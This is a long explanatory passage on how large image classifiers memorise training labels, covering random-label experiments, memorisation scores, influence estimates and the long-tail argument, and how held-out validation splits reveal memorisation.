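# Memorisation of training images by large vision networks, and how validation splits detect it

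## Memorisation, overfitting and the held-out split

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Engineers collect photographs that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network labels those photographs correctly. A large network can reach that point by learning patterns that hold for cats in general, or by memorising the label of each photograph. Only the general patterns help with a new photograph, so researchers keep some labelled images out of training and measure accuracy on those.

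### Training a classifier

A network takes in a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer has one output per class, scaled so that the outputs add up to one, like probabilities.

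The loss measures how wrong those outputs are. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With ten classes, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.30 on every image, and one that assigns 0.99 to the correct label has a loss of about 0.01.

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm draws a small random batch of training images, works out how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) write the step in essentially this form:

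$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \partial_w \, l^{(i)}(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $B$ for the batch, $l^{(i)}$ for the loss on image $i$, and $\eta$ for the step size. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and training usually takes many. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet networks, one set of experiments ran for 64,000 steps of 128 images on a training set of 50,000. Each image therefore went through the network about 164 times, slightly shifted or mirrored at random. The formula contains only the loss on training images. How well the network performs on other images is called generalisation, and it does not necessarily improve as the training loss falls.

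A convolutional network, one of the two main network designs for images, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. It applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect one anywhere in the image. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the network can detect edges first, then textures, then whole objects.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence through layers in which every patch can use information from every other. It has to learn from data most of the spatial relations that are built into a convolutional network. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that vision transformers generalise less well when the training set is too small.

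### The datasets

Four collections of images come up again and again in work on memorisation.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test images are a random 1,000 from each class.
- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same split, but 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images in each.
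- ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. These are ordinary web photographs, most of them around 500 by 400 pixels.
- LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of links to web images together with the text that accompanied them. Its largest list, LAION-5B (2022), has more than five billion entries, and developers have used it to train image generators.

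### More weights than images

An overparameterised network has more adjustable weights than training examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the typical case of a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, or about 33 weights per image. The same network can be overparameterised on one training set and not on another. The largest vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has 632 million weights, which is nearly 500 for each training image in ImageNet-1k but only about two for each image in JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of 303 million.

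The number of weights is a rough guide to what a network can fit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the range of values the weights may take also matters. Still, networks with this many weights per image can usually fit the whole training set without error, even when the labels are random.

Because a large network can fit arbitrary labels, a perfect training score is little evidence that it has found a real pattern. The score would be good evidence if the network would have failed without such a pattern, but a network that can fit any labels would succeed either way. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a theory that is compatible with every possible observation and therefore rules nothing out. They also caution that a perfect training score does not show that the network will do badly on new images.

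### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the model's weights to the training set. They hold the validation split back from training and use it to compare models and decide when to stop. They keep the test set out of both training and model choice, and use it to measure final accuracy.

CIFAR-10 has no validation split, so "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" held back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to decide how long to train. The test set has to be separate from the validation images because choosing a model by its validation accuracy is a way of fitting to those images. Someone who tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy has partly selected for luck on the validation set.

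The organisers of ImageNet never published the labels of the test images, and most papers report accuracy on the validation images instead, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). A "validation accuracy" on ImageNet is therefore often the final reported result. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) avoids this by using the 50,000 official validation images as the test set and 50,000 of the 1,281,167 training images as a new validation split.

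The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on other images from the same source. Hardt and Recht instead define it as loss on unseen data minus loss on training data, so a larger gap is worse under both definitions. The figures below are invented, for three networks on a problem with ten equally common classes.

| Network | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Generalisation gap |
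|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 91% | 9 points |
| B | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| C | 74% | 73% | 1 point |

Networks A and B have the same training accuracy, but B does no better than chance on new images because it has memorised its training labels and learned nothing that carries over. Network C has the smallest gap between training and validation accuracy, but it is still much worse than A because it never fitted the training images well. The gap is useful for diagnosis, but users of the network care about validation accuracy.

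The same effect appears less starkly in real networks. Hardt and Recht report four training runs of their Inception network, with and without two standard precautions, random cropping and a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was 100% in all four, so it could not be used to distinguish the better runs from the worse. Test accuracy ranged from 85.75% to 89.31%.

### Memorising a label, overfitting, and storing an image

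People use "memorisation" for at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Label memorisation concerns single images. A network has memorised an image's label if it gives the right answer only because that image was in the training set. In their survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) set out the definition that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $(x_i, y_i)$ an image and its label. For a classifier, the memorisation score is

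$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{f \leftarrow A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \; - \Pr_{f \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the full set classifies the image correctly, and the second is the same probability when training leaves that image out. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Take an ordinary photograph of a tabby cat that networks get right 99% of the time with it in the training set and 97% of the time without it. Its score is 0.02. A cat photographed from underneath through a glass table might go from 98% to 12%, for a score of 0.86. (These numbers are made up too.)

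The average score over all the training images is training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out images, which is the generalisation gap, apart from the effect of training on one image fewer. So a gap of 9 points, like network A's, means an average score of about 0.09. The gap is the same whether 9% of the images have a score near 1 and the rest near 0, or every image has a score near 0.09. Some earlier researchers defined memorisation as the gap itself. Usynin and colleagues consider that definition dated, partly because an average cannot identify individual images and partly because memorising certain images can raise accuracy on unseen ones.

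Overfitting is a property of the whole network, which overfits when it fits the training set in a way that makes it perform worse on unseen images than it could. Many writers use the word more loosely. Zhang and colleagues apply it to any large gap between training and validation error, and so have to add that overfitting is not always bad. In the stricter sense, a gap shows overfitting only if another network, or the same network at an earlier epoch, does better on unseen images.

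In the ResNet paper, a network with 110 layers and 1.7 million weights had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 6.43% in the best of five runs and 6.61% on average. A network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million weights had a similar training error, below 0.1%, but a test error of 7.93%. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, which seems right, although it gives only one test error for the larger network. Both networks have a generalisation gap of several points, so by the averaging argument both have memorised some labels, but the comparison is evidence of overfitting only in the larger one.

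According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), overfitting requires memorisation, but memorisation can occur without overfitting. It also notes that membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set, can succeed against networks that do not overfit.

Storing an image so that it can be recovered takes much more capacity than storing its label. A label from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels would fit in about 21 kilobytes. The pixels of one image take 3,072 bytes, and those of the whole training set about 154 megabytes. At the usual four bytes per weight, Hardt and Recht's Inception network occupies 6.6 megabytes. That is ample room for every label but far too little for every image at full detail, though the network could in principle hold a small fraction of them.

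A classifier outputs only class probabilities, so any image stored in its weights would be hard to see, but Usynin and colleagues note that models trained without privacy protections are prone to attacks that reconstruct training data. Memorisation is easier to see in image generators, because their output is an image and may be a near-copy of a training image. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, distinguish copying caused by overfitting from copying caused by the data distribution itself. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, studied variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and concluded that the memorisation they found differs fundamentally from overfitting.

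### The assumption behind a held-out split

Accuracy on a held-out sample of images estimates a network's accuracy over all the images that the source could supply, which nobody can measure. The estimate is sound if the held-out images come from the same source as the training images and are independent of them. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Training accuracy fails as an estimate because the weights depend on the images used to compute it. With a proper held-out set, the weights are fixed before testing, so measuring accuracy amounts to estimating an average.

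ImageNet-1k's training and validation images do not quite share a common source. Recht and colleagues explain that the training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. Some of the gap between training and validation performance on ImageNet may therefore reflect the change of source rather than memorisation. Small differences in how images are collected can matter a good deal. When Recht and colleagues repeated the ImageNet procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and they attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images.

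A held-out image is not independent of the training set when it is closely tied to a training image, for instance because both show the same scene a second apart. An example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the problem. One student has memorised the answers to past exam papers, while another has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns and gets 90% of questions right. The second student does much better on fresh questions, but the first scores 100% if the exam reuses old ones. Barz and Denzler found similar reuse in image benchmarks, where 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set.

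## How large networks fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found evidence that large networks can fit labels with no pattern in them. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained standard networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. A random label has no connection with its image, so a network can only get it right by memorising it.

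The experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no filters and connect every input to every unit. One version of Inception lacked batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's outputs to steady training. The runs below used no regularisation, which covers measures to limit overfitting. All figures are percentages.

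| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
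| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Replacing the labels with random ones widened Inception's generalisation gap from 14 points to 90, although the network, its size and the training algorithm stayed the same. Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss stayed flat at first, then fell quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the images. In one version they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroys edges and textures but keeps a consistent link between image and label. In another they shuffled each image differently, preserving little more than its mix of colours. In a third they replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The convolutional networks still reached zero training error. They began to converge sooner on the individually shuffled images and on the noise than on real photographs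 with random labels, perhaps because photographs of one category resemble each other and are harder to tell apart. The paper gives training curves for these versions but no table of test accuracies.

Networks trained with only a fraction of the labels randomised fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily with that level, towards the 90% expected from guessing. So a network can learn the pattern in the correct labels and memorise the wrong ones in the same training run.

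The result also holds at a larger scale, though the fit is slightly less complete. An Inception V3 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with random labels from 1,000 classes, using settings that had not been tuned for random labels, reached 95.20% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Regularisation and the theory of capacity

Regularisation does not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stopped AlexNet from fitting random CIFAR-10 labels, but Inception and the larger MLP still reached 100% training accuracy with it, and the smaller MLP reached 99.21%. Inception reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with random flips and rotations, though both needed more epochs and a changed training schedule. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels with weight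 decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

The networks did not need regularisation to generalise. On ImageNet with true labels, Zhang and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 77.84% with every regulariser on and 59.80% with all of them off. The 18-point drop is large, but 59.80% is still about 600 times better than chance. They concluded that regularisation helps with tuning but is not the basic reason these networks generalise.

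This was awkward for the standard theory, which explains good generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. One measure of those limits is Rademacher complexity. For a set of models $F$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$R = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \; \max_{f \in F} \; \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, $+1$ or $-1$. It is the average agreement between random labels and the best-fitting model in the set. If the models can fit any labels, it is 1. The theory bounds the error on new images by the training error plus this number plus a small term, and a bound of 100% error or more is true of every network. It cannot tell the Inception with 85.75% test accuracy from the one with 9.78%.

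### How many weights it takes

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels. Their theorem states that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can represent any function on $n$ distinct samples of $d$ numbers each. The network uses ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\, 0\}$$

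Here $a$ has $d$ entries, and $b$ and $w$ have $n$ each, which gives the total. The proof is a recipe for choosing them.

1. Multiply the pixels of each image by the entries of $a$ and add up, so that each image becomes a single number. As the images all differ, some $a$ gives a different number for each.
2. Sort the images by these numbers, and place one threshold $b_j$ just below each of them. The lowest image then activates only unit 1, the next only units 1 and 2, and so on.
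3. Choose $w_1$ so that the lowest image gets its label. Then choose $w_2$ to correct the second image, which cannot disturb the first because unit 2 is off there. Carry on to the last image.

Suppose a network projects three images to the values 1, 2 and 3, its three ReLU units have thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the units' output weights. The first image requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second requires $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. The third requires $2.5 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 6 + 0.5w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 10$. The same steps give weights that fit any other three labels.

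For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, so the count is $2 \times 50{,}000 + 3{,}072 = 103{,}072$ weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. The theorem covers a network with one numerical output, but a ten-class network has ten. The ten outputs could share $a$ and $b$ and each have a separate $w$, which would take 553,072 weights, a third of Inception's total.

The construction is close to a lookup table, with one unit per training image. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but does not imply that ordinary training would find them. Fewer weights can also be enough. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, review later constructions in which the number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of images, apart from a term for image size and logarithmic factors. They add that theorists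 have studied convolutional networks much less than fully connected ones. A network whose output does not change when an image is shifted cannot give different labels to two images that are shifted copies of each other.

Trained networks fit far fewer images than these constructions allow. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, trained networks from scratch on larger and larger sets until they could no longer reach 100% training accuracy. With random labels, the largest set a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights but contained far fewer images than the network had weights. Convolutional networks fitted more images per weight than vision transformers or MLPs, even when the labels were random.

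*Déjà Vu* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2018) describes a different memory task, in which a network must tell whether an image belongs to an arbitrary set. A convolutional network with about 300,000 weights did this with 90% accuracy for a set of 20,000 small images, or 15 weights per image. When training also mirrored the images and shifted them by up to a pixel, the set size fell to 10,000. By that standard, Inception has more than enough weights to memorise CIFAR-10, at 33 per image.

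### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise its whole training set might do so even when the labels are true. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* and found that training proceeds differently on real data than on noise.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* trained an MLP for one epoch from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. With noise in place of the images, the differences between examples were no bigger than chance would produce. All images should be equally hard for a network that only memorises, and this was the case only for the network trained on noise.

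In one experiment, researchers randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy through training. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fit the random labels. The network learned the general pattern before the exceptions, which is one reason stopping early can help.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) offers an explanation of this order. Each training step follows the average of the changes that would reduce the error on each image. Changes shared by many images add up in the average, while a change that helps with only one image is divided by the number of images.

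One toy example has four training points and a linear model. Each point has one feature of its own, and all four share another feature that predicts the label. The shared feature's weight grows four times as fast as the others, so by the time the model fits the data, the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight is 0.2. On a held-out fifth point with label −1, the model outputs −0.8, which has the correct sign. If the shared feature is missing, each private weight has to grow to 1, and the output for the fifth point is 0. The model has then fitted each training point separately and learned nothing that applies to a new one. The shared and private parts are much harder to separate in a deep network, so the example illustrates the idea but does not prove that it explains real networks.

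Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisation interferes with fitting noise more than with learning real patterns. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using several regularisers over a wide range of strengths. Dropout worked best, especially combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to fool the network. It sharply reduced how much of the random labelling the network fitted, with little loss of validation accuracy on true labels. This is compatible with the earlier finding that regularised networks can still fit noise, since most can at ordinary strengths, though they take longer. Strong enough regularisation can limit how much noise they fit.

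### Twenty networks with the same random labels

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) tests whether networks that memorise the same random labels also agree about images they have never seen. The study trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions, and the networks within a condition differed only in their random starting weights. The first condition used unmodified CIFAR-10. The second kept the photographs but gave each a fixed random label. The third kept the labels but replaced every image with freshly sampled random pixels, so it resembles the Gaussian-noise condition of 2016 more than the shuffled one. Each network had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and trained on all 50,000 images for up to 100 epochs without altered copies of the images.

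They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_m$ is the set of class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The result is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities. It is largest if each network is certain of one class but the networks split evenly over all ten, because the average then gives every class the same probability while each network's output does not.

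With true labels, the networks' disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks disagreed on the training images while memorising them, then came to agree almost perfectly. On the test images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. With random pixels, test disagreement came close to the level expected if each of 20 networks picked its top class at random, and with random labels on photographs it stayed somewhat below that level.

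The 20 memorising networks' predictions for new images depended on their starting weights. This rules out the possibility that they gave each new image the label of the most similar training image, by a shared measure of similarity, because their predictions would then have agreed.

Attri and Guth then trained networks of eight widths, from layers of 2, 4 and 8 channels up to 256, 512 and 1,024, on five training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. They trained each combination in all three conditions and under two policies for setting the batch size and learning rate (step size), for a total of 240 runs. One policy kept the batch size at 108 and the learning rate at 0.01. The other raised both in proportion to the size of the training set, up to a batch size of 1,728 and a learning rate of 0.16.

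Networks of many widths could fit the true labels, but random labels needed wider networks as the training set grew. The required width grew roughly as a power of the training set size. Under the fixed policy, the exponent was about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels, so a training set 16 times larger needs a network about 3 times wider for random labels and 4 to 7 times wider for random pixels. Because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, an exponent of 0.5 means that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of images, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found.

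The time needed was more surprising. Attri and Guth counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%, using the network four times as wide as their base model, and fitted the results with

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. Under the fixed policy, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, and only $a$ differed. With $b$ at 75,000, the second term is 24 epochs for 3,125 images and 1.5 epochs for 50,000.

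| Condition | $a$ (epochs) | $t_{95}$ for 3,125 images | $t_{95}$ for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34.3 | 11.8 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53.4 | 30.9 |

The network had to see each randomly labelled image fewer times when there were more such images, although no image carries information about another's label. Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not memorise arbitrary image-label pairs independently.

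The formula may have a simpler explanation. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the total number of image presentations, $an + b$. On this view, $b$ is a fixed start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or some 700 updates at a batch size of 108, regardless of the images and labels. After that, each image would need about $a$ presentations. A larger training set spreads the start-up phase over more images, so the number of epochs could fall even if the images do not help each other. One result counts against this explanation, because the number of epochs for random labels also fell under the other policy, where the number of updates per epoch stays constant. But the learning rate was also rising under that policy, which could have shortened a start-up phase, and these runs cannot separate the two effects.

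The fit is based on one run per configuration and at most five training-set sizes per condition, and it is intended as a description, not a scaling law. Results on random pixels were also erratic. With the larger batches, the network did not fully memorise sets of 12,500 or more random-pixel images within 100 epochs.

Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, in which noisy data needed more epochs as the training set grew. They used fully connected networks with 4,096 units per layer, replaced images with Gaussian noise, and counted the epochs taken to reach 100% training accuracy. The two experiments differ in architecture and several training settings, and neither shows which difference reverses the trend, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a general rule.

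### What follows for networks trained on true labels

These experiments show that ordinary networks can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels through ordinary training, but not that a network trained on true labels learns the same way. The evidence on order and speed suggests that it mostly does not, and a network that only memorised could not reach 85.75% accuracy on new images. A network trained on true labels may still have memorised some of them, which memorisation scores can measure.

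A network trained on true labels can still retain details of individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with true labels and attached one extra layer that learned to predict a second, random label for each image from the network's internal features. The extra layer did not influence the rest of the network, yet by the end of training it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed when the network's weights were left at their random starting values, so training had produced features specific enough to tell many individual images apart. The test does not show whether the network used that detail to choose the true class.

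Networks trained on random labels learn something general about images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed that the first-layer filters of these networks come to match the main directions of variation in small patches of the photographs. They trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second round was faster than training from scratch, even after they had scaled the weights back to their original size. With other settings the second round was slower, and in both cases final test accuracy on true labels was lower than after training from scratch.

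The Inception networks trained on true and on random labels both scored 100% on their training images, and only their accuracy on held-out images distinguishes them. This check works even if the person running it doesn't know the labels were shuffled. The network trained on random labels scored about 10% on held-out images, and would have scored about the same if their labels had been shuffled too. A network's confidence cannot replace this check, since Attri and Guth's networks grew more confident on new images while their accuracy stayed near chance.

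Chance-level accuracy on held-out images is a clear sign of memorisation when the labels are random, because they contain no pattern to learn. A network that has memorised a few thousand wrong labels among 50,000 correct ones can still do well on held-out images, and its score can't be used to identify the memorised labels. The held-out images must also be new. If a tenth of them were copies of training images with the same random labels, a network that had memorised the training set would get those right and guess the rest, scoring about 19% with ten classes.

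## Which correctly labelled images are memorised, and whether that helps

Comparing networks trained with and without each image gives a memorisation score, which can identify the individual labels a network has memorised. Measuring the score directly requires training a separate group of networks for every image. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) puts this at millions of training runs for 50,000 images, and introduces a way to estimate the score with only a few thousand.

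### Estimating the score

The estimate comes from many networks that each train on a different random part of the training set.

1. Draw 70% of the training images at random and train a network on them. Repeat with a fresh draw each time, for a total of 2,000 networks on ImageNet, or 4,000 on CIFAR-100 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.
2. Test every network on every training image, including the 30% it did not train on.
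3. For each image, take the accuracy of the networks that trained on it and subtract the accuracy of the networks that did not.

If network $h_k$ trained on the subset $I_k$, the estimate for image $i$ is

$$\widetilde{\text{mem}}(i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \in I_k] \; - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \notin I_k]$$

where $k$ is a random choice among the networks. The saving arises because each network provides evidence about all the images at once.

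Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 networks trained on an image, and 1,386 of them (99%) classify it correctly. Of the 600 that did not train on it, 180 (30%) classify it correctly. The image's memorisation score is the difference, 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69.

Feldman and Zhang also proved a limit on the error. For $t$ networks, let $p$ be the share of images each network trains on or the share it leaves out, whichever is smaller. The average squared error is then at most

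$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

With 2,000 networks and $p = 0.3$, the terms are 0.00167, 0.00071 and practically zero. The square root of their sum is 0.049, so a typical error is at most about 0.05. This limit applies to every possible image, and most images have smaller errors. For the image with a score of 0.69, the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives about 0.02, nearly all of it from the 600 networks that did not train on the image.

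The scores are for networks trained on 70% of the data, which differ a little from networks trained on all of it. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained on 70% reached a test accuracy of 72.3%, against about 76% for those trained on the full set. A network trained on fewer similar images is more likely to need an image in its training set to label it correctly, so the estimates are probably slightly higher than exact leave-one-out scores.

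### A held-out test for one image, and its blind spot

The second term of the estimate is a validation result. Each ImageNet network leaves out about 384,000 training images, and the method records the network's result on each one instead of averaging over all of them. Becker and colleagues describe the score as a validation set of one image. They argue that it really measures whether a network can generalise from the rest of the training set to that image.

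Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same odd-looking cat, both correctly labelled. A network trained without one of them is still trained on the other, so it labels the missing photograph correctly. The exact memorisation score is therefore near zero, even if the network learned the label only from this pair.

Random subsets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose networks classify the cat correctly 99% of the time if they trained on either photograph, and 12% of the time if they trained on neither. A network that did not train on one photograph still has a 70% chance of having trained on the other. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.73, so the score is 0.99 − 0.73 = 0.26. Without the twin, the score would have been 0.87. With two twins in the training set, it would drop to about 0.08. A low score can mean either that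 the network learned a pattern that covers the image or that the training set contains a copy.

### Which images score high

Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. About 32% of ImageNet's training images (some 410,000) had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. MNIST had few high scores, as expected given its thousands of similar examples of each digit.

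Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class. Those with scores near one were unusual but correctly labelled, ambiguous, or mislabelled. The score cannot separate these groups, because a network has to memorise a wrong label in much the same way as an unpredictable right one. *APEX* (2026) summarises work suggesting that the difference matters because more data could fill the gaps that unusual valid images reflect, but would not remove the uncertainty in noisy ones.

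Different networks tend to memorise the same images. On CIFAR-100, the images with high memorisation scores for ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet overlapped heavily with those for ResNet-50, and the differences seemed to follow differences in accuracy. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of methods for removing the influence of chosen training images, found that two transformers had the same lopsided distribution of scores as ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with a small group of highly memorised images. The transformers' scores on CIFAR-10 were slightly lower than those of ResNet-18, which the study attributes to their earlier training on other data.

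Feldman and Zhang tested whether the memorised images were useful by removing them and training again. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points without the 32% of ImageNet images that scored 0.3 or more, and by about 2.6 points without a random 32%. The memorised images therefore helped somewhat more than average, even though some of them have wrong labels. The likely reason is that most randomly chosen images are easy and add little to what the network learns from the others.

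The comparison does not isolate the benefit of memorising labels. Removing an image also removes its pixels, from which the network may learn features that help with other classes. Both losses are also small, given that a third of the training set was removed.

### Pairs of training and test images

A sharper test looks for individual test images that depend on individual training images. The influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ is the same subtraction, applied to the test image:

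$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\text{test image } j \text{ correct, } i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{test image } j \text{ correct, } i \text{ left out}]$$

Feldman and Zhang selected pairs of images with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and its influence on the other image was at least 0.15. They calculated both values from networks they had already trained.

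| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend strongly on one training image. The two images in a pair usually look alike in some easily described way and are unusual for their class.

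They then trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with and without the training images from these pairs, 100 times each. Removing those images lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The training images therefore helped almost entirely on the test images they resembled.

Part of that benefit is an artefact, because CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always a pair of this kind. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs were mostly similar images from different sources.

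On ImageNet, the selected pairs have a modest effect. If their average influence on the 1,462 test images is between 0.15 and 0.4, they account for roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points of accuracy. Weaker influences, which the selection excludes, could add to this.

### The long-tail argument

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) had predicted such pairs. His argument starts from the fact that a class contains many kinds of image. "Bird" covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will contain just one example of many rare kinds.

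A training set of 50,000 images may contain only one example of some kind of image, with a label the network cannot work out from the other images. If that kind makes up about one in 50,000 of all images, memorising the label probably helps with future images of that kind. If the kind is far rarer, memorising the label brings almost no benefit, because another such image will hardly ever appear. One example isn't enough to tell how common its kind is, so a training procedure that avoids memorising the useless examples will also fail to memorise useful ones. The most accurate procedure therefore memorises both.

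In his mathematical model, Feldman treats each kind as a single point with one true label and draws the frequencies at random. Let $n$ be the number of training images, and $\alpha$ the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. In the simplest case,

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples misclassified}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

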